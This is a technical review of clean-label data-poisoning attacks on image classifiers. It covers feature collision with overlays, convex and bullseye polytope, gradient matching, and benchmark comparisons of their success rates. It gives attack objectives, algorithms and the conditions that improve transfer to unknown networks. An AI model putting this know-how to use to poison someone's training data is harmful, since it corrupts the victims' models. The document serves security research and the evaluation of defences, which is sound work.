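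Shafahi and colleagues give a similar explanation for the real network. They say the poison exploits flaws in how the early layers respond to pixels, and training with the correct label repairs those flaws. Their plots show the poison returning to the frogs, but the explanation about early layers remains an interpretation because the plots contain only the final features and can't show which layers were responsible.

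The 23 degrees and the fraction of a degree are also harder to compare than they look, because the tests differed in more than whether the other layers could change. In the frozen test, the last layer started from random weights with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01, whereas in the fine-tuning test it started from pretrained weights with a rate about 540 times smaller. The fine-tuning settings alone left the boundary much less room to move. Still, the poison returned to the frogs while the boundary stayed almost still, so its return didn't require moving the boundary.

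The set-up is also odd. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the victim fine-tunes on the same CIFAR-10 pictures that trained the network, now with poisons among them. The attacker would have to insert the poisons only for the last few epochs. This differs from downloading a network and fine-tuning it on new pictures.

### An overlay and fifty poisons

To keep the target and the poisons together during fine-tuning, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, a step they call watermarking:

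new b = γt + (1 − γ)b

Here γ is the opacity of the overlay, which the paper sets at 0.2 or 0.3. If a pixel has the value 200 in a photo of a bird and 100 in a photo of a dog, overlaying the bird on the dog at an opacity of 0.3 gives 130. The usual search for a collision then starts from the blended picture.

An ordinary poison resembles the target only through a pixel pattern that the network can learn to ignore. A poison with an overlay also contains a weak version of the target bird's actual shape and colours. The network needs those to recognise birds, so it is harder for retraining to separate the poison from the target without also damaging what the network has learned about birds.

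Training could still separate a single poison from the target by a feature peculiar to that poison. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used about 50 poisons made from different base images, or 0.1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

When the attack succeeded, the plots showed that training still moved the poisons towards the base class but, unlike in the single-poison case, the target moved with them and crossed the boundary. The boundary again stayed almost where it was. The fine-tuned classifier therefore misclassifies the target because the target's own features change, not because the boundary turns past it, as happens with the frozen classifier.

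Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and attacked 30 random targets at each setting. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was lower at 20% opacity than at 30%. With 50 poisons and 30% opacity, the network misclassified birds as dogs in about 60% of attempts. With only 30 attempts, the uncertainty range is roughly 42% to 75%, which includes the 53% success rate for getting random airplanes misclassified as frogs.

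These rates come from a weak network, which classified only 74.5% of clean test pictures correctly. In later tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attack succeeded 92% of the time in a close copy of the original set-up, but only 4% when they replaced the network with a ResNet-18.

### Testing each ingredient

Shafahi and colleagues also checked whether the attack needs all its parts. They used 50 poisons against one airplane that the clean network recognised with about 70% confidence, and left out one ingredient at a time:

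| Version | Different base images | Overlay | Search for a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| One base image reused | No | Yes | Yes | Failure |
| Blending only | Yes | Yes | No | Failure |
| No overlay | Yes | No | Yes | Failure |

They conclude that all three ingredients are necessary, but one target is too few to establish that, because even the complete attack fails on nearly half of random airplanes. If leaving out an ingredient made no difference and each version had an independent 53% chance of success, the three reduced versions would all fail together about one time in ten.

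The feature plots add some support because they show where the poisons and the target moved, not just the final classification. Huang and colleagues also describe the overlay as critical to the attack's success. A firm estimate of each part's contribution would require the same comparison on many targets.

Each blended poison is partly a picture of the bird with the label "dog", so blending comes close to adding the target itself with the wrong label, which is not allowed. If blending alone had worked, the collision would have been unnecessary. But blending alone failed on the one target tested, which suggests that the collision contributes something.

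### Is the poison still invisible?

With the overlay, the attacker's search starts from a picture that already contains the faint bird. The search penalises differences from that picture rather than from the original photo of the dog, so a poison can have a low penalty and still differ visibly from the original.

Shafahi and colleagues argue that at 30% opacity the overlay is often hard to recognise on small CIFAR-10 pictures, and that a labeller would almost certainly still label the frog correctly. They consider the overlay noticeable at 50%. They also concede that the dogs with a faint bird in them look better than the frogs with a faint airplane, some of which do not look clean even at 30%.

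Most of these pictures are probably still labeled correctly, because the dog or frog remains the main subject. But the alterations are much easier to see than in the dog-and-fish poisons, and the fine-tuning attack needed the overlay to succeed.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest making the added content look natural instead of faint. An airplane could fly in the background of a frog picture, or, to have one person mistaken for another, the attacker could use group photos that show both. An inspector might see the addition and have no reason to object. The researchers did not report a test of this idea, and poisons made this way could no longer be described as nearly identical to ordinary training images.

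## Surrounding the target when the victim's network is unknown

A collision survives retraining on a frozen feature extractor only if the attacker computed it on that same extractor. An attacker who does not know the victim's network has to make the poisons on substitute networks and hope that they also work on the victim's. Convex polytope and its successor, bullseye polytope, make this more likely by placing several poisons around the target in feature space instead of moving each one on top of it.

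### Degrees of ignorance

An attacker can be ignorant of more than the network's weights. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) divide an attacker's knowledge and power into four parts: the input features the attacker can see, the victim's learning algorithm, the training examples the attacker has, and the features the attacker can change. They then weaken the attacker in one part at a time.

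In one test, the attacker's substitute had one hidden layer fewer than the victim's network. Adversarial examples made from handwritten digits fooled the substitute 99% of the time but the victim's network only 10% of the time, so success on a substitute can be a very poor predictor of success on the victim. StingRay, a clean-label poisoning attack from the same study, transferred better with the same mismatch. On images, it moves several poisons towards the target in a substitute's feature space. It succeeded in 83% of attempts on the substitute and about two thirds on the victim's network. However, it could use up to 64 poisons per target, and it always aimed for the class that the attacker's network ranked second, which should be the easiest to reach.

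Zhu and colleagues later cited this work among those that had demonstrated clean-label poisoning only when the attacker knew the victim's network completely. They overlooked its tests with weakened attackers, though none of those tests involved a large set of unfamiliar architectures.

### Why a collision stays in one network

Two networks can classify photos equally well and still compute different features. A collision made on one network can fail on the other because some pixel patterns affect only one of them. A difference in the order of the features would not by itself break the collision, because two equal lists stay equal when both are reordered in the same way.

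Take the made-up extractor with one feature again, where u is 1 for an airplane's shape and −1 for a frog's, and let v, w and z be the strengths of three faint patterns that ordinary pictures lack. Four networks each compute one feature. The target is an ordinary airplane, whose feature is 1 in all of them. The attacker knows only networks A and B:

| Network | Feature | Ordinary frog | Frog with v = 0.1 | Frog with v = w = 0.1 |
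|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u + 20v | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | u + 20w | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | u + 10v + 10w | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | u + 20z | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A poison made for A alone collides with the airplane in A, moves halfway to it in C and has no effect in B or D. A poison made to collide in both A and B also collides in C, which the attacker has never seen, because C responds to a mixture of the same patterns. It still has no effect in D. Substitute networks therefore help to the extent that the victim's network responds to the same patterns as they do. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes this overlap in terms of subspaces, the sets of directions in which small changes fool a model. The more dimensions these subspaces have, the more likely those of two models are to intersect significantly.

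Experiments with matched images support this view. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses image inversion, which alters an image of one class until a network represents it almost exactly like an image of another. The altered image contains only those features of the imitated image that the network uses. A second network that relies on features missing from the altered image will represent the two images differently.

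*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* reports related tests on vision and hearing. A metamer here is an artificial picture or sound that produces the same activity as a natural one at some stage of a network. People often could not recognise metamers matched at late stages, and their accuracy on a network's metamers was closely correlated with that of other networks. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks respond to, and a feature collision uses such differences.

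A collision can fail even when the victim's network has the same architecture as the attacker's. Aghakhani and colleagues extended the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which the attacker has a single ResNet-18 with a frozen extractor. Feature collision's success rate fell from 22% in the original benchmark to 6% when the victim used a ResNet-18 with different weights.

### Colliding in many networks at once

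The obvious remedy is to make the poisons collide with the target in several substitutes. With k poisons p₁, …, pₖ and m substitute extractors f₁, …, fₘ, Zhu and colleagues minimise

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(pⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where i runs over the networks and j over the poisons. The denominator is there because some networks produce longer lists or larger numbers than others. Without it, those networks would dominate the sum.

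This ensemble version of feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight victim networks that Zhu and colleagues tried. Each added substitute network places more conditions on every poison, and the victim's network is still not among those used in the search. Memory also limits how many substitutes the attacker can use at once.

Placing poisons close to the target in feature space is not always enough to get the target misclassified. For example, if the target is at (1, 1) in a two-dimensional feature space, poisons at (1.3, 1) and (1, 1.3) are each only 0.3 away. A classifier with the score x + y − 2.15, where a positive score means the base class, gives both poisons 0.15 and the target −0.15. It fits both poisons and still classifies the target correctly because both poisons lie on the same side of the target.

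### The convex polytope guarantee

If the poisons are instead at (0, 2) and (2, 0), each is 1.41 from the target, almost five times as far as before, but the target lies halfway between them. No straight boundary can have both poisons on one side and the target on the other. If a linear classifier gives the poisons scores of 0.2 and 3, it must give the target their average, 1.6.

With more poisons, the points "between" them fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with poisons at its corners. Three poisons form a triangle and four can form a pyramid. Zhu and colleagues prove that two statements are equivalent:

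1. Every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in the base class also puts the target there.
2. The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, f(t) = Σⱼ cⱼf(pⱼ), with coefficients cⱼ that are never negative and add up to 1.

To get from the second statement to the first, compare the base class with any one other class. Let s(x) = w · f(x) + b be the amount by which the base class outscores it. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the constant b passes through the average unchanged, and

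s(t) = Σⱼ cⱼs(pⱼ)

If every poison's score is positive, their weighted average is too. The same is true when the base class is compared with each of the other classes, so the base class has the highest score.

For the other direction, suppose the target lies outside the polytope, and let q be the point of the polytope nearest to it. Draw a boundary halfway between the target and q, perpendicular to the line joining them. The whole polytope lies on q's side, since otherwise it would contain a point nearer to the target than q. This boundary classifies every poison as the base class and the target as something else, so the first statement is false.

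The guarantee has two conditions, and real attacks rarely meet either one exactly. The first is that the victim's last layer fits all the poisons. In a later test with five poisons, the retrained networks put only 84% of them in the base class. The attack can still succeed when one poison is misclassified, because the target's score is an average of the poisons' scores. With equal coefficients, for example, scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2 give the target a score of 0.4, which is still positive.

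The target also has to lie inside the polytope in the victim's feature space, not just in the substitutes'. Five points span at most four dimensions, and ResNet-18 has 512 features, so almost any difference between the networks will leave the target slightly off the polytope. What the attacker can hope for is that it stays near. If r is the gap between the target's features and the weighted average, then

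s(t) = Σⱼ cⱼs(pⱼ) + w · r

and the attack is certain to work against that other class if the length of r is less than the average score divided by ‖w‖. This is the condition for a single poison with the distance to the polytope in place of the distance to the poison.

More positions are close to a polytope than to a single point. Suppose the attack still works when the target is within 0.5 of either one. Around a single point, the target can lie anywhere in a circle with an area of 0.79, while around the line segment between (0, 2) and (2, 0), that area grows to 3.61. Zhu and colleagues make the same argument in general terms and conclude that their attack tolerates larger differences between networks.

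### Computing the polytope

The attacker looks for poisons that enclose the target in every substitute:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼfᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

with cᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1 for every network i, and no pixel value more than ε from its value in the base image

The coefficients can differ from one network to the next, so the target may sit near one corner of the polytope in one feature space and in the middle of it in another. The search alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

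1. Hold the poisons fixed and find the best coefficients for each network. This uses forward-backward splitting, the method behind the original attack. Each round takes a gradient step on the coefficients and then moves them to the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to 1.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed and take one gradient step on the pixels of all the poisons.
3. Clip the pixels to the limit ε and start again, for up to 4,000 rounds.

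For poisons at (0, 2) and (2, 0) and a target at (1.5, 0.5), the first step would give coefficients of ¼ and ¾. The gap would then be zero, so the second step would not move the poisons.

Zhu and colleagues also use dropout to vary the substitutes during the search. Dropout switches off each neuron with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average output the same. Each round therefore optimizes the poisons against a slightly different network without using more memory.

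The first step takes most of the time, although they expected it to be quick because it adjusts only five numbers per network, while the second has to work back through all the substitutes. When Aghakhani and colleagues timed the process, making five poisons with 18 substitutes took about 17 hours on one graphics processor, and the first step accounted for about 15 of them. Much of that time went on checking whether each new set of coefficients was an improvement and on forcing the coefficients to add up to 1.

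### The experiments

Both papers use nearly the same set-up. They train the substitutes and the victims' original networks on 4,800 CIFAR-10 training images per class. The victim then fine-tunes on 500 other training images, 50 per class. As in the tests of ε, five of the ship images are poisons meant to make the victim classify a target frog as a ship, and the attack is repeated for 50 different frogs.

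For the attack on a frozen extractor, the 18 substitutes cover six architectures with three dropout rates each. Six of the eight victim networks share these architectures but have different weights, which both papers call the "gray-box" setting. The other two, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, have architectures absent from the substitutes. Convex polytope's success rate reached or came close to 50% on most of the eight. Aghakhani and colleagues report that convex polytope beat ensemble feature collision by 20 percentage points on average.

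Success rates for this version were below 5% under end-to-end fine-tuning. Strangely, it never succeeded on ResNet-50, one of the substitute architectures, and did best on ResNet-18, which was not among them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger network learns to distinguish the poisons from the target despite their similar features, and that ResNet-18 is less able to do this.

They therefore enclose the target at several depths of each substitute network, not only in the final features. A network cut short is weaker, so it should be less able to separate the poisons from the target, and it also adds variety to the set of substitutes. Success rates then rose above 60% on all the victims whose architectures the attacker had used. GoogLeNet, which was not among the 12 substitutes in this test and differs from them more than the other victims do, remained very hard to attack.

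### Moving the target to the centre

The convex polytope objective is zero as soon as the target touches the polytope, so minimizing it does not move the target further inside. For example, if the poisons are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), a target at (2, 0) lies on the triangle's edge, halfway between the first two. The coefficients ½, ½ and 0 reproduce the target exactly, so the objective is already zero and the search ends there.

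Suppose the victim's network places the target 0.5 lower relative to the poisons, at (2, −0.5), which is outside the triangle. A classifier with the score y + 0.25 then gives every poison a positive score but gives the target −0.25, so the guarantee no longer holds. A target at the triangle's centre, (1.33, 1.33), would move to (1.33, 0.83) and stay inside. No shift shorter than 0.94, in any direction, could move it outside.

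Bullseye polytope brings the target to the centre by fixing every coefficient at 1/k:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The attacker now needs the plain average of the poisons' features to match the target's. The algorithm can therefore skip its slow first step, finding the coefficients.

Matching the average is a much weaker demand than making each poison collide. Write f̄ for the poisons' average features in one network. Then

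(1/k) Σⱼ ‖f(pⱼ) − f(t)‖² = ‖f̄ − f(t)‖² + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖f(pⱼ) − f̄‖²

Ensemble feature collision reduces the left side. Bullseye polytope reduces the first term on the right, and the second term measures how widely the poisons are spread. For the triangle with the target at its centre, the left side is 7.11 and the first term on the right is 0, so all of the 7.11 is spread. Feature collision would pull the three poisons together, whereas bullseye polytope leaves them where they are. Setting all coefficients to 1/k in Zhu and colleagues' objective gives the bullseye objective. Aghakhani and colleagues point this out, correcting Zhu and colleagues' statement that it gives ensemble collision.

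Convex polytope starts with equal coefficients, but they become unequal almost at once because the first step gives more weight to the poisons already nearest the target. Aghakhani and colleagues measured this using the entropy of the coefficients, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 when five poisons count equally and falls as the coefficients become less equal. In convex polytope, the entropy settled at about 1.70, the same as for 3.2 equally weighted poisons, so nearly two of the five effectively contributed nothing.

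To check whether the benefit came from centring the target or just from fixing the coefficients, they tried nine other fixed sets with unequal values. The more equal sets generally did better, most clearly on unfamiliar architectures. This result supports the idea better than their theoretical argument does. They argue that the order of the images should not affect the result of training, and cite a theorem by which such a result can be written as a function of an average over the poisons. They concede that the features averaged in the theorem may differ from the network's own.

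### How much centring gains

With a frozen extractor, 4,000 rounds of the search took 1,002 minutes for convex polytope and 47 for bullseye polytope. The headline gain of 7.44 percentage points comes from a slower variant, which averages each poison's features over three random dropout draws and took 88 minutes. That gain is also averaged over the whole search, including the early rounds, when bullseye polytope was ahead partly because it converges faster. When both attacks stopped after 800 rounds, plain bullseye polytope led by 42.5% to 37.25%.

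The gain was larger with end-to-end fine-tuning, at 18.25 points for the plain attack and 26.75 for the variant with three draws. These figures compare the attacks after 1,500 rounds, a limit Aghakhani and colleagues set to save time. Convex polytope might have caught up somewhat with the 4,000 rounds its inventors allowed, but few attackers would wait that long, since 1,500 rounds already took 1,180 minutes. The three-draw variant took 98 minutes. Aghakhani and colleagues list 15 minutes for the plain attack, but they also state that convex polytope was 36 times slower, which implies about 33 minutes. Neither attack worked on GoogLeNet.

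Adding poisons helped steadily. These results are for a frozen extractor after 800 rounds:

| Poisons | Share of the 500 images | Poisons that the trained network classified as ships | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 82.33% | 28% |
| 5 | 1% | 84.45% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 86.57% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 88.98% | 57.75% |

Using more poisons raised the success rate, although it generally did not bring their average closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the gain to a better chance of outnumbering the ordinary frogs near the target. With 25 poisons, which made up 5% of the images, the attack succeeded 75% of the time. Bullseye polytope took about seven minutes to compute ten poisons, roughly the same as for five. Convex polytope took 603 minutes for ten and succeeded 51.25% of the time.

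### The attacker's training data

In all these experiments, the attacker trained the substitutes on exactly the images that trained the victim's extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues also trained the victims' extractors on 2,400 images per class and gave the attacker another set of 2,400 per class. When the two sets had half their images in common, the variant with three dropout draws still led convex polytope by 8.56 points. When they had none in common, the success rates of both attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring hardly helped.

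Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test and concluded that their attack "may remain powerful" without the victim's training data. It worked better on large networks such as DenseNet-121 than on small ones such as MobileNetV2, and they attributed this to large networks overfitting more. A success rate of one in four or five is still a threat to anyone with many potential targets. Even the test without shared images favors the attacker, because both halves came from the same collection, with the same ten classes and the same kind of photo. An attacker who had to gather pictures independently might succeed less often.

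The number of substitutes matters at least as much. In the benchmark with a single ResNet-18, which also had a tighter pixel limit of 8 out of 255, bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the attacker's own network and 10% on a ResNet-18 with different weights. On four other architectures it succeeded 6% to 9% of the time, barely better than feature collision at 4% to 7%. On TinyImageNet, its success rate fell from 100% on the known network to 10.5% on unfamiliar ones. Centring the target makes the attack far stronger when the attacker knows the extractor, but it cannot make up for a lack of varied substitutes. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* describes transferability as generally high, but targeted poisoning transferred poorly in these tests.

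### Several photos of one object

To attack an object whose exact photo the attacker cannot predict, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced f(t) in the bullseye objective with the average features of several photos of that object:

f(t) → (1/n) Σₗ f(tₗ)

They tested this on the Multi-View Car dataset, which has photos of 20 cars taken every three or four degrees through a full turn. They shrank the photos to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels and kept the 14 cars that clean networks recognised at least 90% of the time. They chose "frog" as the base class to avoid counting natural mistakes as successes, because networks that misclassified the cars usually labelled them as ships. The attacker received up to ten evenly spaced views of each car and still made only five poisons.

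With a frozen extractor and five known photos, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of the photos from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than with one known photo. With end-to-end fine-tuning, the gain was 12 percentage points. The attacker needs no more poisons for five photos than for one, because the average is still a single point in feature space.

Using an average also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the poisons enclose the average of the known photos, and the classifier has two classes. The average then gets a positive score for the base class. Since this score is the average of the photos' scores, at least one photo must be misclassified, but the others need not be. If the front and the side of a car lie far apart in feature space, their midpoint may resemble neither. With a success rate near 50% per photo, a camera that takes many frames would also produce about as many correctly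 classified frames as misclassified ones, unless the attack's failures are concentrated in certain cars or angles.

Gradient matching generalises better across angles, at least when the victim trains from scratch. In later experiments on the same cars, the attacker had ten photos of each, controlled 1% of CIFAR-10 and could change pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. Matching only the direction of the target's gradient, as Geiping and colleagues had done, gave an average success rate of 64% on unseen photos across four architectures. Matching the gradient's length as well raised the rate to 83%. Different views of one car tend to have similar gradients, so a poison gradient close to the target's in both direction and length also lowers the attacker's loss on other views.

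In those runs, the substitute had the same architecture as the victim. When the architectures differed, success depended heavily on the choice of substitute. Poisons made on VGG11, an older and simpler design, succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18 and 61% on LeViT, a network with transformer attention layers. Poisons made on ResNet-18, the usual choice in this research, succeeded only 17% of the time on VGG11 and 10% on LeViT.

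The success rate fell when the attacker flipped and cropped the known photos to imitate variety instead of using real photos from different angles. This was probably because the poisons then had to cover changes that don't occur in photos taken while walking around the car.

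## How often the attack works under common test conditions

Published success rates for feature collision range from 0% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the network attacked, how the victim trains it, the number of training images and the limit on pixel changes, so a higher rate in one paper doesn't mean a stronger attack.

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the main experiment behind each attack and then changed one condition at a time. Most of their results come from 100 trials, each with a randomly drawn target image, base class, set of base images and one of ten pretrained networks. Earlier work had used 30 trials per setting for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, with the same pretrained networks every time and few pairs of classes. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 9 with 30.

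### Changing one condition at a time

The rebuilt feature collision attack is the fine-tuning version, which uses 50 overlaid poisons against an AlexNet variant. The rebuilt convex polytope attack uses five poisons among 500 images, with a frozen ResNet-18.

| Change to the rebuilt experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| The original paper's pair of classes | 80% | 83% |
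| Normalisation and augmentation, with Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Normalisation and augmentation, with SGD | 51% | 19% or 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Extractor trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

The original experiments used Adam, a training rule that gives each weight its own step size, and no data augmentation, which is the random cropping and mirroring of training pictures. Most people who train image classifiers use augmentation and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has one step size for all weights. With both changes, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. The appendix of the same paper lists 12% for convex polytope, with no explanation of the difference.

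Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are harder to poison, but their results support this only for the convex polytope attack. Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD than with Adam, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in its success rate from 92% must therefore have come from augmentation or from normalisation, a rescaling of the pixel values introduced in the same step. Even for convex polytope, the effect of SGD is uncertain because the paper's list of CIFAR-10 networks includes no ResNet-18 trained with Adam.

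Adding augmentation to normalisation also raised the AlexNet variant's test accuracy from 74% to 82%. A more accurate network may leave fewer images near the decision boundary. Its features may also depend less on exact pixel patterns, which would make collisions harder to create. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The change of architecture also complicates the paper's conclusion that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable. Feature collision's success rate fell to 16% when the extractor was trained on CIFAR-100 and the victim's images came from CIFAR-10. But that extractor was a ResNet-18, and switching to a ResNet-18 had already cut the success rate to 4%. Convex polytope, which was tested on a ResNet-18 from the start, did better with the CIFAR-100 extractor.

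The attack's success rate can change when an experiment is rebuilt. Shafahi and colleagues got 53% of random airplanes classified as frogs, while the rebuilt attack reached 80% on the same pair of classes. The rebuilt version fine-tuned for 20 epochs instead of 10. Its learning rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.001 × 0.5⁶ = 0.00015625, but the correct product is 0.000015625.

### Why a percentage budget misleads

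Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether equal percentage budgets make results comparable by keeping the poison budget at 1% and varying the size of the training set. They ran this test in a reproduction of each attack's original experiment, and again with both attacks under identical conditions, using a frozen feature extractor and a tighter limit on pixel changes.

| Training pictures | Poisons | Feature collision, rebuilt | Convex polytope, rebuilt | Feature collision, identical conditions | Convex polytope, identical conditions |
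|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 2% | 19% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 98% | 22% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 82% | 23% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

In the rebuilt experiments, convex polytope is far ahead with 500 pictures and far behind with 50,000, so which attack looks better depends on the size of the set. A larger set gives the attacker more poisons but also puts more ordinary pictures around the target, and the two attacks evidently respond differently to these changes.

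The number of classes also matters, because clean-label poisons usually all come from the base class. With ten classes of equal size, 1% of the training data equals a tenth of the base class. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the base class is about 0.1% of the data, so an attacker restricted to it cannot poison 1% of the data by altering existing pictures.

To estimate how much training data an attacker could realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted where the first 100 results came from. The most common source for each class supplied between five pictures (frogs) and 14 (dogs), and 8.3 on average. An attacker who controlled one popular website might therefore supply roughly a tenth of a class if the victim collected pictures this way. In a set with 1,000 classes, that would be 0.01% of the data.

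Some high success rates depend on poisoning a much larger share of the class. For example, feature collision reached a 93% success rate with 250 poisons among 2,500 pictures. That set has only 250 pictures per class, so if all the poisons come from the base class, no clean pictures of that class remain.

It also matters whether poisons replace clean pictures or are added to them. If a class has 250 pictures and the attacker makes 25 poisons, replacement leaves 225 clean pictures, while addition leaves all 250. Xu and colleagues note that replacement makes the attack easier because it removes clean data and slightly raises the poisoned share. They still use it, as earlier targeted attacks did, although a real attacker would usually have no control over the victim's clean pictures.

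### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set fixed conditions for comparing attacks. Every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and base images, and may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The victim trains with SGD, normalisation and augmentation, which also crops and mirrors the poisons. The benchmark has three settings:

- **Frozen extractor, known network.** A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 supplies the features. The victim trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, including 25 poisons.
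- **Frozen extractor, unknown network.** The attacker makes the poisons on the ResNet-18, but the victim uses a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. The result is the average of the two.
- **Training from scratch.** The victim trains a new network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, including 500 poisons. The result is the average over the three architectures.

A frozen extractor is a sensible choice for the victim because the training set is small. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 2,500 clean pictures reached 60% accuracy, while one with a pretrained extractor reached 80%.

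| Attack | Frozen, known network | Frozen, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

In this test, only bullseye polytope is a serious threat to a known frozen extractor, and only gradient matching often works when the victim trains from scratch. Gradient matching's average combines success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. On the same networks, feature collision succeeded in 0, 1 and 3 of 100 attempts, respectively.

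Ordinary mistakes could account for part of the lowest success rates. A ten-class classifier with 80% accuracy misclassifies 20% of pictures. If it spreads those mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it puts a random picture in any given wrong class about 2% of the time, even without poisons.

A second version of the benchmark uses TinyImageNet. Feature collision succeeded 49% of the time against a known frozen extractor, a higher rate than on CIFAR-10, and bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch. The attacker had 250 poisons, a smaller percentage of the training set than in the CIFAR-10 version. But TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the attacker could alter half the base class instead of a tenth, which may explain much of the improvement.

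Some published figures conflict. The paper's appendix gives lower results for a known frozen extractor on CIFAR-10, at 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope. For feature collision on unknown TinyImageNet networks, the results page by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gives 32%, but the paper's main table and appendix both give 2%, so the 32% is probably a typo.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

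The most recent success rates without any defence come from *SAGE*. Its tests follow the benchmark but use 500 poisons in all three CIFAR-10 attacks and 20 trials per figure:

| Attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one more success raises it by five percentage points. Feature collision succeeded in three trials at the tightest limit and seven at the loosest, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The plausible range for the 15% rate at the tightest limit is about 5% to 36%, which includes the 18% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured with 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures.

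The results for gradient matching are harder to reconcile. The attack succeeded 75% of the time in *SAGE* and 45% in the benchmark, although both trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with 500 poisons and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Chance alone would seldom produce a 30-point gap with these numbers of trials, so a difference between the set-ups probably explains some of it.

The two tests of a "transfer-learned" ResNet-18 also seem to differ in how the model was trained. Undefended victims classified about 94.6% of clean pictures correctly in *SAGE* and 80.4% in the benchmark. The *SAGE* figure is close to the 95% that Schwarzschild and colleagues reached by training a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10. The extractor in *SAGE* may already have been trained on CIFAR-10, or more layers than the last may have been retrained.

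Xu and colleagues also found feature collision weak in the benchmark's frozen setting. They left out convex polytope because a single attack took more than an hour, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision. They used gradient matching to attack the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, pairing each airplane with all nine base classes and testing each combination on eight networks. The average success rate was 79%, but few combinations were close to that average. The attack worked on all eight networks in 59% of combinations, and on fewer than 40% of the networks in another 17%.

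They also found exceptions to the benchmark's low success rates for bullseye polytope against training from scratch. On a VGG-13, it succeeded about two thirds of the time against easy targets and never against hard ones. On TinyImageNet, its success rate ranged from 34% to 75% across groups of targets, with a budget of only 0.05%, or 50 poisons. The groups appear to have been very small, since all the rates are multiples of 1/32, which is what testing four images on eight networks would give.

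All these tests of feature collision used convolutional networks that are small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to large modern encoders. The nearest evidence comes from a student thesis (Peery, 2023) on a different attack, gradient matching, which it extended with rules for choosing which images to poison. The victim fine-tuned DeiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), on tasks such as CIFAR-10. The choice of objective greatly affected the attack's strength, but this doesn't show how well feature collision would work against such a network.

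### From 100% to 15–35%

The dog-and-fish experiment differs from the later tests in almost every respect:

| | Dog and fish | Benchmark, known network | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Features | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |
| Classes | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Training pictures | 1,801 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Poisons | 1, added | 25, replacing | 500, replacing |
| Pixel limit out of 255 | None, or 2 | 8 | 8, 16 or 22 |
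| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 80.4% | 94.6% |
| Feature collision's success | 100% | 22% | 15–35% |

In tests on dogs and fish, the attack succeeded every time even when each pixel value could change by at most 2 out of 255, so a strict pixel limit is not enough to stop it. Adding cats as a third class made no difference, but nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with ten classes of large photos.

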